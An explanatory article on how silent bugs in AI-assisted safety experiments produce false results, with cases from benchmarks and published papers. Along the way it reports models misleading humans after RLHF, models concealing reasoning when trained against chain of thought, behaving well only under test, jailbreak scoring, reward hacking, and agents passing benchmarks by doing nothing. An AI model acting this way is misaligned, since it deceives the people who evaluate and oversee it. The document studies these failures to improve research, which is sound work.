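# How reliable are AI safety experiments that non-experts write with AI coding assistants?

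## Who writes safety experiments with AI, and what counts as an invalidating bug

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it relies on safety experiments, which test an AI model's behaviour, training or internal workings to find out whether the model is safe or how to make it safer. These experiments run as computer programs, so for years only people who could program carried them out. Now people who can't program can run them too, using coding assistants, which are AI tools that write code on request. Some assistants are chatbots that return code for the user to copy. Others, known as coding agents, also run the code, read the output and continue by themselves. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

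A person with little training can now use an AI coding assistant to run an experiment on AI behaviour and chart the results without writing any code. A bug in the assistant's code can make the conclusion false even though the program runs and the numbers look believable. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens to non-experts in AI safety, so any estimate has to rely on related evidence, such as the error rates of the coding tools and the track record of research code written by humans.

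### The parts of a small safety experiment

Alexis Wang's project, completed in early 2026, shows the usual parts of such work. Wang did it in a "sprint", a short course in which each participant does one piece of technical work. BlueDot Impact (2026), which runs the sprint and other AI safety courses, published a summary of the project.

The project began with the question of whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are less sycophantic than ordinary models, meaning less prone to tell users what they want to hear. Wang took the prompts, the texts sent to the models, from an existing test set called ELEPHANT, which pairs real moral conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" with versions that tell the same story from the other party's side. A program made the model calls, sending each prompt to each model and storing the reply. A scorer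 then reduced each reply to a verdict for or against the narrator. A model that backed the narrator in both versions had contradicted itself and counted as sycophantic on that pair. The sycophancy rate was 0.49 for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.66 for V3, a related ordinary model. The written claim was that reasoning models show less moral sycophancy.

Experiments on a model's internals follow the same basic structure. Nanda (2025) gives beginners one such exercise in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*. They collect 32 happy and 32 sad prompts and record the model's average internal activity on each set. They then add the difference between the two averages to the model's internal activity while it writes, and another model rates whether the text has become happier.

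Ready-made software has reduced the amount of code a safety experiment needs. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a test consists of a dataset, a "solver" that obtains an answer for each item, and a scorer. The institute's *Tutorial* includes a complete test of cybersecurity advice in about twenty lines. Even a test this short involves important decisions, such as which model grades the answers. The model under test grades its own unless the user names another grader.

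A coding assistant can write all of this code, and AI can do other parts of the experiment too. In Nanda's exercise, a language model also writes the prompts and does the rating. Another sprint participant, Faw Ali, built a tool that takes a plain-language description of a benchmark and has an agent generate the whole scaffold. UK AISI offers an add-on that teaches coding agents to monitor a running test, read its logs and analyse the results. The human may do little more than pose the question and decide to accept the answer.

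### Three kinds of inexperience

"Non-expert" here means someone inexperienced in at least one of programming, machine learning and experimental design. Many people have one or two of these skills but not all three.

The sociologists, biologists and policy analysts who have begun to build experiments with AI agents may understand controls and confounders well but be unable to read the code. Software engineers who move into safety read code fluently but may not know what a normal result looks like for a given model. In its project guide for these engineers, BlueDot Impact steers them towards replicating evaluations because, it says, this work does not require deep expertise in machine learning. Of the three skills, coding, machine learning and experimental design, the last is the hardest to learn from a course. Nanda assumes his readers know basic Python and introductory machine learning,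 but he calls experiment design a deep skill and admits he does not know how to teach it except through experience.

Coding assistants fill some of these gaps better than others, because they write the code but the user still has to check it. A biologist may ask for a control condition without noticing that the program sends the control group the same prompt as the other groups. An engineer would probably notice that, but might take a score no better than guessing as evidence of a weak model when the test is broken. An error rate measured in first-year programming students therefore may not apply to either of them.

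### The case for letting AI write the code, and the case against

In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, published by BlueDot Impact in March 2026, Sam Dower advises newcomers to use AI for all the coding in a 30-hour sprint. To "vibe-code" is to have an AI write the program and to direct it based on how the program behaves, without working through each line. Dower's main argument is that a sprint should build research taste, meaning a sense of which experiments to run and how to interpret surprising results. Taste develops only through many rounds of trying, and time spent coding leaves less time for those rounds. Dower adds that participants who code less will run more experiments and have more time for the write-up, which brings feedback and the next opportunity. Dower also regards coding with AI as a skill in its own right, one that the most productive safety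 researchers already use.

Dower grants that the author must be sure the code carries out the intended experiment. Dower's proposed check is to have the same model summarise the code and then "keep asking it questions until you are confident it is doing it right." The checking therefore ends when the author feels confident, even though a fluent but mistaken explanation can make the author confident too. It also relies on the author to think of the right questions, which is difficult for someone who does not know where such programs go wrong.

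Elsewhere, BlueDot asks for more coding skill than the vibe-coding article might suggest. BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* recommends a project only to people who can read and review code, fix errors and write basic functions. According to the course page for its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, BlueDot also expects participants to be comfortable with coding, and gives them a weekly check-in with a safety expert and about eight peers. It encourages people who do not fit the profile to apply anyway and lists teachers and policymakers among its most valued past participants, but directs anyone who cannot code towards a written project. By BlueDot's description, then, the typical participant is a weak or middling programmer with some supervision, and less often a complete beginner working alone.

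Zihao Liu (2026), in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, worries about a surge of non-technical researchers who have less support than that. Liu calls their AI-written pipelines "shadow engineering", meaning software that no one has built or tested to professional standards. A bug in ordinary software usually causes a crash or a broken feature, but in a safety experiment it can look like a finding about the model. Liu gives the example of an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. If a bug fixes the reward at zero, the model has nothing to learn from and behaves at random, and the researcher may conclude that a countermeasure has stopped the reward hacking. Similarly, a scorer that recognises refusals by the word "cannot" will fail to count "I will not help you" as a refusal. Liu also notes that the process is circular,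 because an AI that may itself be unreliable writes the test of whether another AI is reliable.

The mechanisms Liu describes are sound, but there is little evidence of how often they lead to false results. Liu doesn't estimate how many non-experts write safety experiments with AI assistants or cite a case in which one of them published a false result, and the statistics on faulty AI code come from general software development. Liu recommends fixed random seeds, sealed software environments and versioned datasets, which help other people obtain the same result again, even if a bug caused it. Of the measures Liu recommends, only code review and tests of individual components could find the bug.

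The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests built on Inspect, take a middle position. In their *Technical Contribution Guide*, they encourage the use of coding agents, report that agents currently work best in partnership with a human, and require a human to review and test all AI-written production code before submission. This rule now applies only to fixes and updates to existing evaluations, because the collection no longer accepts code for new ones.

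Time is the practical obstacle to any such rule. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), the astronomer Rory Barnes says that agents can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but that validating it takes days or weeks. This is one scientist's experience, not a measurement, and a sprint project may need far fewer lines. Still, a participant with 30 hours for the whole project cannot spend weeks checking code. BlueDot's advice makes sense if the sprint is meant to train researchers, but it is harder to defend when participants publish their findings, as BlueDot urges them to do.

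### Silent bugs and invalidating bugs

A silent bug is a code error that causes no crash or warning and leaves output that looks plausible. A bug is invalidating if fixing it would change the experiment's conclusion. A bug can be either without being the other. For example, a bug that produces a refusal rate of 140% may be invalidating, but it isn't silent, because the rate is clearly impossible.

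A scorer in UK AISI's tutorial shows how the same silent bug can be harmless or can invalidate an experiment. The scorer marks answers to mathematics problems by prompting a model to judge whether two expressions are equivalent, and it accepts an answer only if the reply is exactly "yes", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. The prompt tells the grader to add no other symbols, but if the grader replies "Yes." with a full stop, the scorer marks a correct answer wrong and shows no error message. If this happens once in 500 problems, it makes no difference. But the model under test also does the grading, so two models being compared may add the full stop at different rates. If one adds it a fifth of the time, it loses credit for a fifth of its correct answers, and the weaker model may score higher.

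Whether a bug invalidates a result also depends on the claim. Wang found that 52% of the automatically rewritten Reddit posts had lost important details. Excluding those posts lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial. The flawed data therefore still supported the claim that the models are sycophantic, though not a claim about the exact rate. The same reasoning applies to bugs in code. The two models' rates differed by 17 points, so a 13-point error affecting only one model could have produced most of that difference.

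Some experiments fail without a bug because the code correctly follows a poor specification (the description of what the code is supposed to do). Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* treats whether a test measures what it claims to measure separately from code quality. It is harder to tell a bug from a poor specification when a coding assistant writes the code, because the specification may be only two sentences long and the assistant settles everything it leaves open, such as which model does the grading. A workable rule is to count a line as a code error if the experiment's author, on seeing it, would agree that it is not what they meant.

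### From an error to a surviving false result

An error in scientific code does damage only if the faulty line runs, the error meaningfully changes the result and the wrong result looks plausible. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* (Soergel, 2015) made an early estimate of the number of such errors by multiplying the number of lines of code by the error rate per line and the probability of each of these three conditions. Soergel called the inputs "rank speculation". For a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis of 100,000 lines, they gave two damaging errors per run, and Soergel put the probability of a wrong output at effectively 100%. (If errors occur independently, an average of two implies about 86%.) For a rigorously tested program of 1,000 lines, the estimated probability was 5%.

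A version suited to AI-written safety experiments starts with the places where an error would matter, then adds the people who might catch it. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| n | places in the code where an error would change the conclusion | 20 |
| p | chance that any one of these places is wrong | 0.05 |
| s | chance that such an error is silent | 0.5 |
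| m | chance that the author misses a silent error | 0.6 |
| v | chance that outsiders miss it as well | 0.8 |

The expected number of surviving errors is L = n × p × s × m × v. With these inputs, the code contains one conclusion-changing error on average (20 × 0.05). Half of such errors are silent, which leaves 0.5. The author misses 60% of those, so 0.3 reach the write-up, and outsiders miss 80% of those, so L = 0.24. If errors arise and survive independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 1 − exp(−L), or 21% here. If the author missed only 20% of silent errors (m = 0.2), L would fall to 0.08 and the chance to about 8%.

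Inexperience does harm mostly by raising m, though a vague specification can raise p as well. Coding agents, less obviously, raise s. Soergel put the chance of plausible wrong output at 50% for the careful short program and 10% for the sloppy long one, because testing removes the errors that produce absurd results. An agent that runs its own code and fixes every crash also removes obvious errors before the author looks. Fewer errors remain, but a larger share of them are silent, so a program that runs on the first attempt is weaker evidence of correctness than it used to be.

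The formula's weakest assumption is independence. One misreading of the specification can cause errors in several places, and an assistant that misread it may repeat the mistake when the author asks for an explanation. For given inputs, this clustering leaves the average L unchanged but concentrates the errors in fewer experiments. Authors also differ in the share of silent errors they miss. If half of them miss a fifth and the other half miss all of them, the average m is still 0.6 and the overall risk is still about 20%, but the risk is 8% for the first group and 33% for the second.

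## How a safety experiment can run cleanly and still be wrong

Whether an author notices a silent bug depends partly on where it is in the experiment, because bugs in different parts affect the score differently. Some make the score surprisingly good, some make it disappointing, and many produce a score so ordinary that nobody questions it.

### What the model receives

A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers, called its chat template, show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Software has to add these markers to every prompt. Commercial services do this automatically, but a script that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) may have to do it itself. If the script sends bare text, the model may continue the prompt as if it were a document, or answer less cautiously than usual. A researcher who sees fluent replies with few refusals may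 conclude that the model's safety training is weak. *ASCII Attack* (2026) tested the effect of bypassing the template. The refusal rate seemed to shift by 52.5 percentage points when software searched for refusal phrases, at least three times the shift found by judging the replies' content.

Many safety experiments consist of changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Suppose a script prepares a system prompt that warns against flattery but sends the model only the user's message. Both conditions then receive identical input, so the researcher sees similar rates of flattery and reports that the warning makes no difference.

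Part of the input can also go missing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm that should go off when the text sent to a safety classifier changes in character. Safety classifiers are programs that label text as harmful or harmless. In one condition, harmful passages sat inside harmless texts of 2,152 to 6,098 characters. The loading code kept only the first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of 300 examples the classifiers received no harmful text. All 800 runs in the study finished without an error, and the alarm still went off in this condition because the surrounding harmless text differed from ordinary prompts. Readers would have thought the system could detect hidden harmful text. The corrected paper describes these runs as measuring detection of the surrounding text.

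### Training data, losses and layers

When an experiment trains a model, the test set must contain examples the model hasn't seen. Suppose someone is training a detector of deceptive replies. The coding assistant makes five paraphrases of each example and only then splits them all at random into training and test data. The training set now contains another version of almost every test example, which is a form of data leakage. The researcher sees 97% accuracy but learns little about how the detector would handle a new kind of deception.

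Leakage is harder to establish when outsiders don't know what a model trained on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that about a third of the tasks from HCAST, one of METR's main task collections, have solutions that models could have seen in training. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found public solutions for only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks. Leaving out all public tasks generally changed time horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop comes from a handful of tasks of a type the model is unusually good at.

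Bugs can also enter through the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers who train a model to give safer replies normally calculate the loss only on the reply. If the code includes the prompt as well, and a typical example has a 300-token prompt and a 30-token refusal, 91% of the tokens in the loss come from the prompt. The model then spends most of its training learning to write like a user. The researcher sees the loss fall smoothly, finds little change in the model's behaviour, and may conclude that this kind of safety training doesn't work.

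A similar mistake can happen in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Developers often want to keep the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, out of the reward, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but conceals what it is doing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI made the same kind of mistake in some training runs and found out only after building a system to search for such cases automatically. Both companies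 have many experts, so inexperience can't be the only cause of such bugs.

Experiments on a model's internals can go wrong by intervening at the wrong layer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and an intervention such as the "happy" direction in Nanda's exercise usually acts at one of them. The widely used Transformers library has one list for the layers and another for their outputs. Both count from zero, but the list of outputs begins with the input to the first layer. Item 10 in that list is therefore the output of the tenth layer, while item 10 in the list of layers is the eleventh layer. A script that measures the direction at item 10 of one list and applies it at item 10 of the other is off by one layer. Neighbouring layers are often similar, so the researcher may see a real but weakened effect. A larger error may produce no effect at all, which looks like evidence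 that the model doesn't represent happiness at that depth.

### From reply to score

Calls to a model over the internet can fail because the connection drops or the script sends too many requests in a minute. An assistant asked to stop the script from crashing may add an error handler that catches the failure and returns an empty text or a score of zero. If zero means "not harmful", the failed calls lower the reported rate of harm, and the spreadsheet still looks complete. Some researchers choose a rule like this deliberately. The main scorer in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts failed calls as refusals. It also never counts a reply shorter than ten characters as a successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules.

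A scorer can also misread a clear reply, and the size of the error is unknown until someone checks. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in language models, hand-checked 67 replies that a filter had flagged as refusals. Four were long, substantive answers that contained a refusal phrase. Removing them lowered the ratio under study only slightly, from 2.25 to 2.15. The order of the checks can matter too, because a model may answer "yes" and then use a word that the refusal filter recognises. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) therefore looks for an answer before it looks for a refusal. The order affected only 38 of 23,544 replies and changed no reported rate by more than 0.2 points.

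Leaving out unusable replies avoids giving them a false verdict, but it shrinks the denominator, the number of cases behind a percentage. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to distinguish 100 stand-ins for toxins from 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, so its detection rate rests on 43 items and its false-alarm rate on 63. If it refused mainly the obvious toxin stand-ins, the remaining ones are harder than average, and the detection rate understates what it can recognise. *BioFirewall* reports these counts, but if a script deletes the unusable replies and prints only the two percentages, the researcher will naturally assume that each rests on 100 items.

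### A 15-point effect made of empty replies

Suppose a researcher tests whether a long safety instruction makes a reasoning model refuse more harmful requests. Without the instruction, 100 of the model's 200 replies are refusals, or 50%. With it, 60 of the 200 replies are empty, and 70 of the other 140 are refusals. The scorer counts an empty reply as a refusal, so the script adds 60 to 70, divides by 200 and reports 65%.

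The researcher sees 400 completed rows and a chart in which refusals are 15 percentage points higher with the instruction. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The two arms do differ, but in how often the model returned nothing. Among the replies that contain any text, the refusal rate is 50% in both arms, so the 15-point effect does not exist.

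| How the scorer treats the 60 empty replies | Refusal rate in the treated arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| As refusals | 130 of 200 (65%) | +15 points |
| As compliance | 70 of 200 (35%) | −15 points |
| Leaves them out | 70 of 140 (50%) | none |

Leaving out the empty replies is the best of these rules, but it assumes that the model would have refused at the same rate in the missing cases as in the rest. If the requests that produced empty replies were unusual, the instruction could have a real effect that this experiment can't show. The researcher would have to run those 60 calls again to find out.

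The treatment itself can cause one arm to have 60 empty replies and the other none. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes how a reasoning model can use up its whole output allowance on thinking and return nothing. Longer prompts lead to longer reasoning, so adding a long instruction raises the risk. In that study, 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%) came back empty. With a larger allowance and one retry, the loss fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%, depending on the condition. An assistant that sets a low output limit to save money could therefore create the effect in the example even if the scoring formula is correct.

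### When a broken test makes a model look safe, and when dangerous

Whether a scoring error makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is depends largely on how the scorer classifies replies that match nothing it checks for. The rule-based scorer in *PandaGuard* (2025) counts a jailbreak as successful unless the reply begins with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry". An empty reply therefore makes the model look dangerous, and so does a refusal that begins with any other phrase. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses a rubric that counts a reply with no relevant content as a refusal, so the same empty reply makes the model look safe.

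Whether a refusal or failed reply should count as wrong also depends on the test's purpose. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments, counts 3,696 refusals and 90 empty or failed replies as wrong answers. That is reasonable because a simulator that doesn't answer is useless. But if a test of hacking skill used the same rule, a model that refused or ran out of time would look incapable, and a reader might find that reassuring.

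If a test contains only harmful requests, a model can also get a perfect score by refusing everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models requests written in look-alike characters. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, so they seemed about equally safe. But one also refused 99% of the harmless requests written the same way, while another refused only 30%. With a different set of characters, one model refused everything because it couldn't read the text.

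Zhang and colleagues found twelve defects in their measurements, one of which led them to withdraw a result. Six of the defects made models look safer than they were, and the researchers think broken safety evaluations fail this way by default. Six is only half, though, and all twelve defects come from one project. They also found a large error in the other direction, with their automated judge flagging 61% to 70% of replies to harmless prompts as jailbreaks.

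When an experiment compares two arms, the damage a bug does also depends on whether it affects both equally. If 30% of replies are empty in both arms and the scorer counts them all as refusals, a true difference of 20 points in the refusal rate shrinks to 14, which can make a useful safety measure look weak. If only the arm with the safety measure has empty replies, the scorer adds false refusals to that arm alone, which can make a useless measure look effective.

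### The Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty experiment

In February 2026 a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published an experiment that Claude Code had run almost entirely by itself. It tested Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty, the idea of keeping a model permanently unsure whether a situation is real, since the model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

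The researcher described the idea, and Claude Code turned it into a simpler experiment, wrote the code, made 400 model calls, evaluated the replies and wrote nearly all of the article. This took about a day, including roughly two hours of the researcher's time. The researcher spent part of those two hours catching mistakes. For example, Claude Code began writing an evaluation script even though the agreed plan was for sub-agents (separate sessions of the same tool) to read the replies.

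The experiment varied two things independently in a 2×2 design. Half of the runs included a planted note, supposedly from an earlier session, that encouraged bad behaviour such as favouring the company's own products. Half of the runs, with and without the note, included a warning that someone might have altered the model's input to test its alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each did 50 advisory tasks in all four conditions. Before answering, the model had to list its three most likely biases or misaligned impulses. Eight sub-agents then scored 50 replies each on whether the list identified the problem in the note and whether the answer followed the note.

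The warning appeared to help. Among runs with a planted note, detection rose from 90% to 100% for Claude and from 52% to 82% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also followed the note less often, in 6% of runs instead of 30%. No sub-agent recorded a detection in runs without a note.

However, one sub-agent flagged a data quality problem that affected 68% of the runs. The researcher disclosed this in a separate note about the process. The note also mentions a data parsing bug that a sub-agent caught and the researcher later confirmed, which may be the same problem. Neither the note nor the article explains what went wrong in the affected runs, or whether the published percentages come from before or after any fix. The article's list of limitations doesn't mention the problem, so its effect on the conclusion is unknown.

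If 68% refers to all 400 runs, the problem affected 272 of them. Each of the eight sub-agents received a batch of 50 replies, so at least six must have received affected runs, and at least five of those did not report the problem. Only 200 runs had no planted note, so at least 72 of the affected runs had one and belonged to the comparison behind the main result. GPT-4o's improvement in that comparison amounts to 15 runs out of 50. If the problem was more common in one condition than the other, with or without the warning, it could have created or hidden a difference of that size. If it affected both conditions equally, the improvement may be real and only the exact percentages wrong.

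The sub-agents also had access to the hypothesis when they scored the replies. The article acknowledges this weakness, which would remain even if the code were perfect.

### Scorer faults in published agent benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, receive far more scrutiny than a newcomer's project but have similar faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven of the ten, a passing score did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. The tasks themselves were flawed in seven of the ten, with problems such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the skill being tested.

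One of these faults closely resembles the empty-reply example. The airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes requests that an agent should turn down, such as changes to a ticket that doesn't allow them. An agent that returns nothing passes these tasks and scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs were too limited. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, faulty text matching inflated scores by 5.2%.

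Other scorers reject correct work. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, and Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". Some tasks were also ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After these problems were repaired and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), the score rose to 95%. The benchmark's makers checked the new results and accepted them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Grading accounts for only part of the increase. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the underestimate from overly strict grading at 17%, and the benchmark's makers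 attribute much of the increase to the new scaffold.

In some tasks, METR told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues also list a scoring bug in HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These cases don't give an error rate for small safety experiments. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks for their popularity, and people who know how to program built them. A newcomer's scorer is usually simpler, so it has fewer places for errors, but far fewer people look at it. Researchers have since begun to build safeguards into new benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist and has a separate agent calculate every score, using standard code that the agent under test did not write.

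### Safety results that changed after someone checked the code

Analysis code can distort a result even when every reply has the right score. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The code contained a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction under 3 March 2026. The change matters to anyone who quotes a single model's figure, but it is much smaller than the stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

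The study of classifier alarms needed much more repair. Its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous public one. One concerns a new method that had seemed better than an older one at detecting weak changes, finding 10 out of 10 where the older method found 4. But the older method had only 100 reference scores, while the new one had the average of 500. With the same 500 scores, the older method also found all 10, and did so faster. The paper withdraws the claimed advantage, although the direction of its main findings is unchanged. The project's script for comparing 225 numbers in the paper with the stored results can catch a copying error, but it would pass an unfair comparison like this one because the numbers match.

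Researchers sometimes disagree about whether an experiment has a bug. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly. The paper reported that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A second model, the reward model, stood in for the human judge.

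Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran this work's code because they wanted to build on it. They got the original result, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. As they explain in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the code cut each story to a short opening passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code didn't give the reward model any of the story, so the model could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Fluri and colleagues supplied full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had ended at about 50%.

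This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the model from learning the task, but weaker evidence that it caused the misleading behaviour. When Fluri and colleagues cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The newer model or the changed prompts may have removed that pattern by themselves. Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human judges.

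The original authors stand by their claim. In their reply, printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they argue that popular training software often shortens texts in this way. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. If so, the code did what they intended, and any fault lies in the specification. But according to Fluri and colleagues, the original paper mentioned neither choice, so its readers could not have known that the model was usually answering questions with most of the story missing.

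## How often AI tools write incorrect research code

The bugs described so far were found because someone happened to look, so they can't show how common such bugs are. To measure that, researchers have to get AI models to write many programs and compare each result with an answer they already trust. Some have done this for scientific and machine learning code.

### Crashes are easier to count than wrong answers

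Large studies of faulty AI code can leave out silent bugs. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems. About 61% failed to compile, meaning the computer couldn't translate them into a form it could run, and the rest produced errors while running. Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because judging those requires working out what the program should have done. Most of the models were small, and even the commercial ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are now old.

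*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, were one of the two types the studies reported most often. That finding depends partly on what researchers chose to study, so it doesn't show how often models make these errors. The paper also describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers. Respondents found syntax errors the easiest to fix and had more trouble diagnosing misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. These harder errors often don't stop a program from running.

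### Wrong numbers from programs that run

Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, counted programs that crashed separately from programs that produced wrong numbers. They asked five models to write programs for problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, using methods designed for quantum computers. They kept the problems small enough for conventional software to solve, which gave them the correct answers. A program passed if its output came within a set tolerance of the correct answer. If it failed, the model saw the output and tried again, up to ten attempts in total. In half of the runs, it also saw the correct answer.

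First attempts usually failed, even though the prompts came from people who knew the field and, for the hardest problems, could include step-by-step instructions. Averaged over the five AI models, the pass rate was 29.5% on a problem about modeling a magnet, 25.3% on one about dividing a network in two, and 12.8% on one about the energy of a hydrogen molecule. It was 0.5% on a particle physics problem and zero on one about electrons in a solid.

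GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, did best. The table shows its attempts on four of the problems. The last two columns can be calculated from the study's published totals because each run stopped at its first correct answer.

| Problem | Failed attempts | Failures that gave a wrong number | Correct attempts | Share of all numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 45 | 17 | 76–80 | about 18% |
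| Dividing a network | 42 | 22 | 76–80 | about 22% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 43 | 39 | 76–80 | about 33% |
| Particle physics | 670 | 478 | 13–36 | over 90% |

Someone without the correct answers would have seen only the numbers, and between a fifth and nearly all of them were wrong, depending on the problem. On the fifth problem, which involved electrons in a solid, GPT-5.2 rarely produced a number, because three quarters of its failures were programs that ran out of time.

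Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their failures shift from code that doesn't run to code that gives inaccurate results. The clearest example is the particle physics problem, where DeepSeek-V3.2 failed all 800 attempts but gave a wrong number in only about three. GPT-5.2 failed less often but gave 478 wrong numbers, so someone relying on crashes to reveal errors would have missed far more of them with GPT-5.2.

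The result was the opposite for the hydrogen molecule, where GPT-5.2 gave 39 wrong numbers and Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, gave about 620. A stronger model can therefore produce far fewer silent errors on a problem it can solve, but more on one that is slightly too hard for it. Five models are also weak evidence for a general trend, and most of DeepSeek's failures came from mixing explanations into the code, which has little to do with its ability in physics.

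Showing the models the correct answer made no significant difference to their success. Baresi and colleagues infer that developers who don't have the correct answer may still reach a correct solution within a few rounds. But even when the model didn't see the correct answer, the test software used it to decide whether another round was necessary. A researcher who doesn't have the correct answer would have no reason to continue once the code produced a plausible number.

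### An omission copied from a source paper

Code can also be wrong because it faithfully follows a flawed description. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Idaho National Laboratory. The team's software, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to add a published model of how an irradiated ceramic releases tritium when heated.

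Radiation damages the ceramic, and tritium gets trapped in the damaged spots. Heat repairs the damage and frees the tritium. The source paper had omitted the term for this repair from one of its equations, and the agent omitted it too. The program ran, but it overestimated the trapped tritium and didn't respond properly when the damage was repaired. Human review and extensive testing exposed the error after automated checks alone had failed to detect it.

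Anyone who asks an assistant to reproduce a published safety method runs the same risk, because papers often leave out details that the code needs. The reviewers at Idaho knew enough physics to notice that something was missing, but a newcomer checking the code against the paper would have found that the code matched the paper.

In a second project, Bhave and colleagues asked Codex to read data points off a published graph. It left out some points and made others up without indicating any uncertainty, so the team had to read them by hand. Two projects are too few to provide an error rate, but they show that people accept the risk because agents save time. By the team's informal comparison, work that had taken an experienced contributor four or five days took about six hours with an agent.

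### Rebuilding machine learning papers

Machine learning research is closer to safety experiments than quantum physics is, and its published results can serve as the known answers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on one result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had one attempt to reproduce each result within a set tolerance. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the runs from their logs and saved outputs, treating the agents' own reports as unverified. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

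The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 runs, or 18%. Their success depended heavily on what the papers' authors had released:

| What the agent had to do | Best agent's result |
|---|---|
| Run the released code with the released data and trained model | 14 of 34 papers (41%) |
| Train the model first, using the released code | 9 of 33 papers (27%) |
| Write the code from the paper's description | 5 of 33 papers (15%) |

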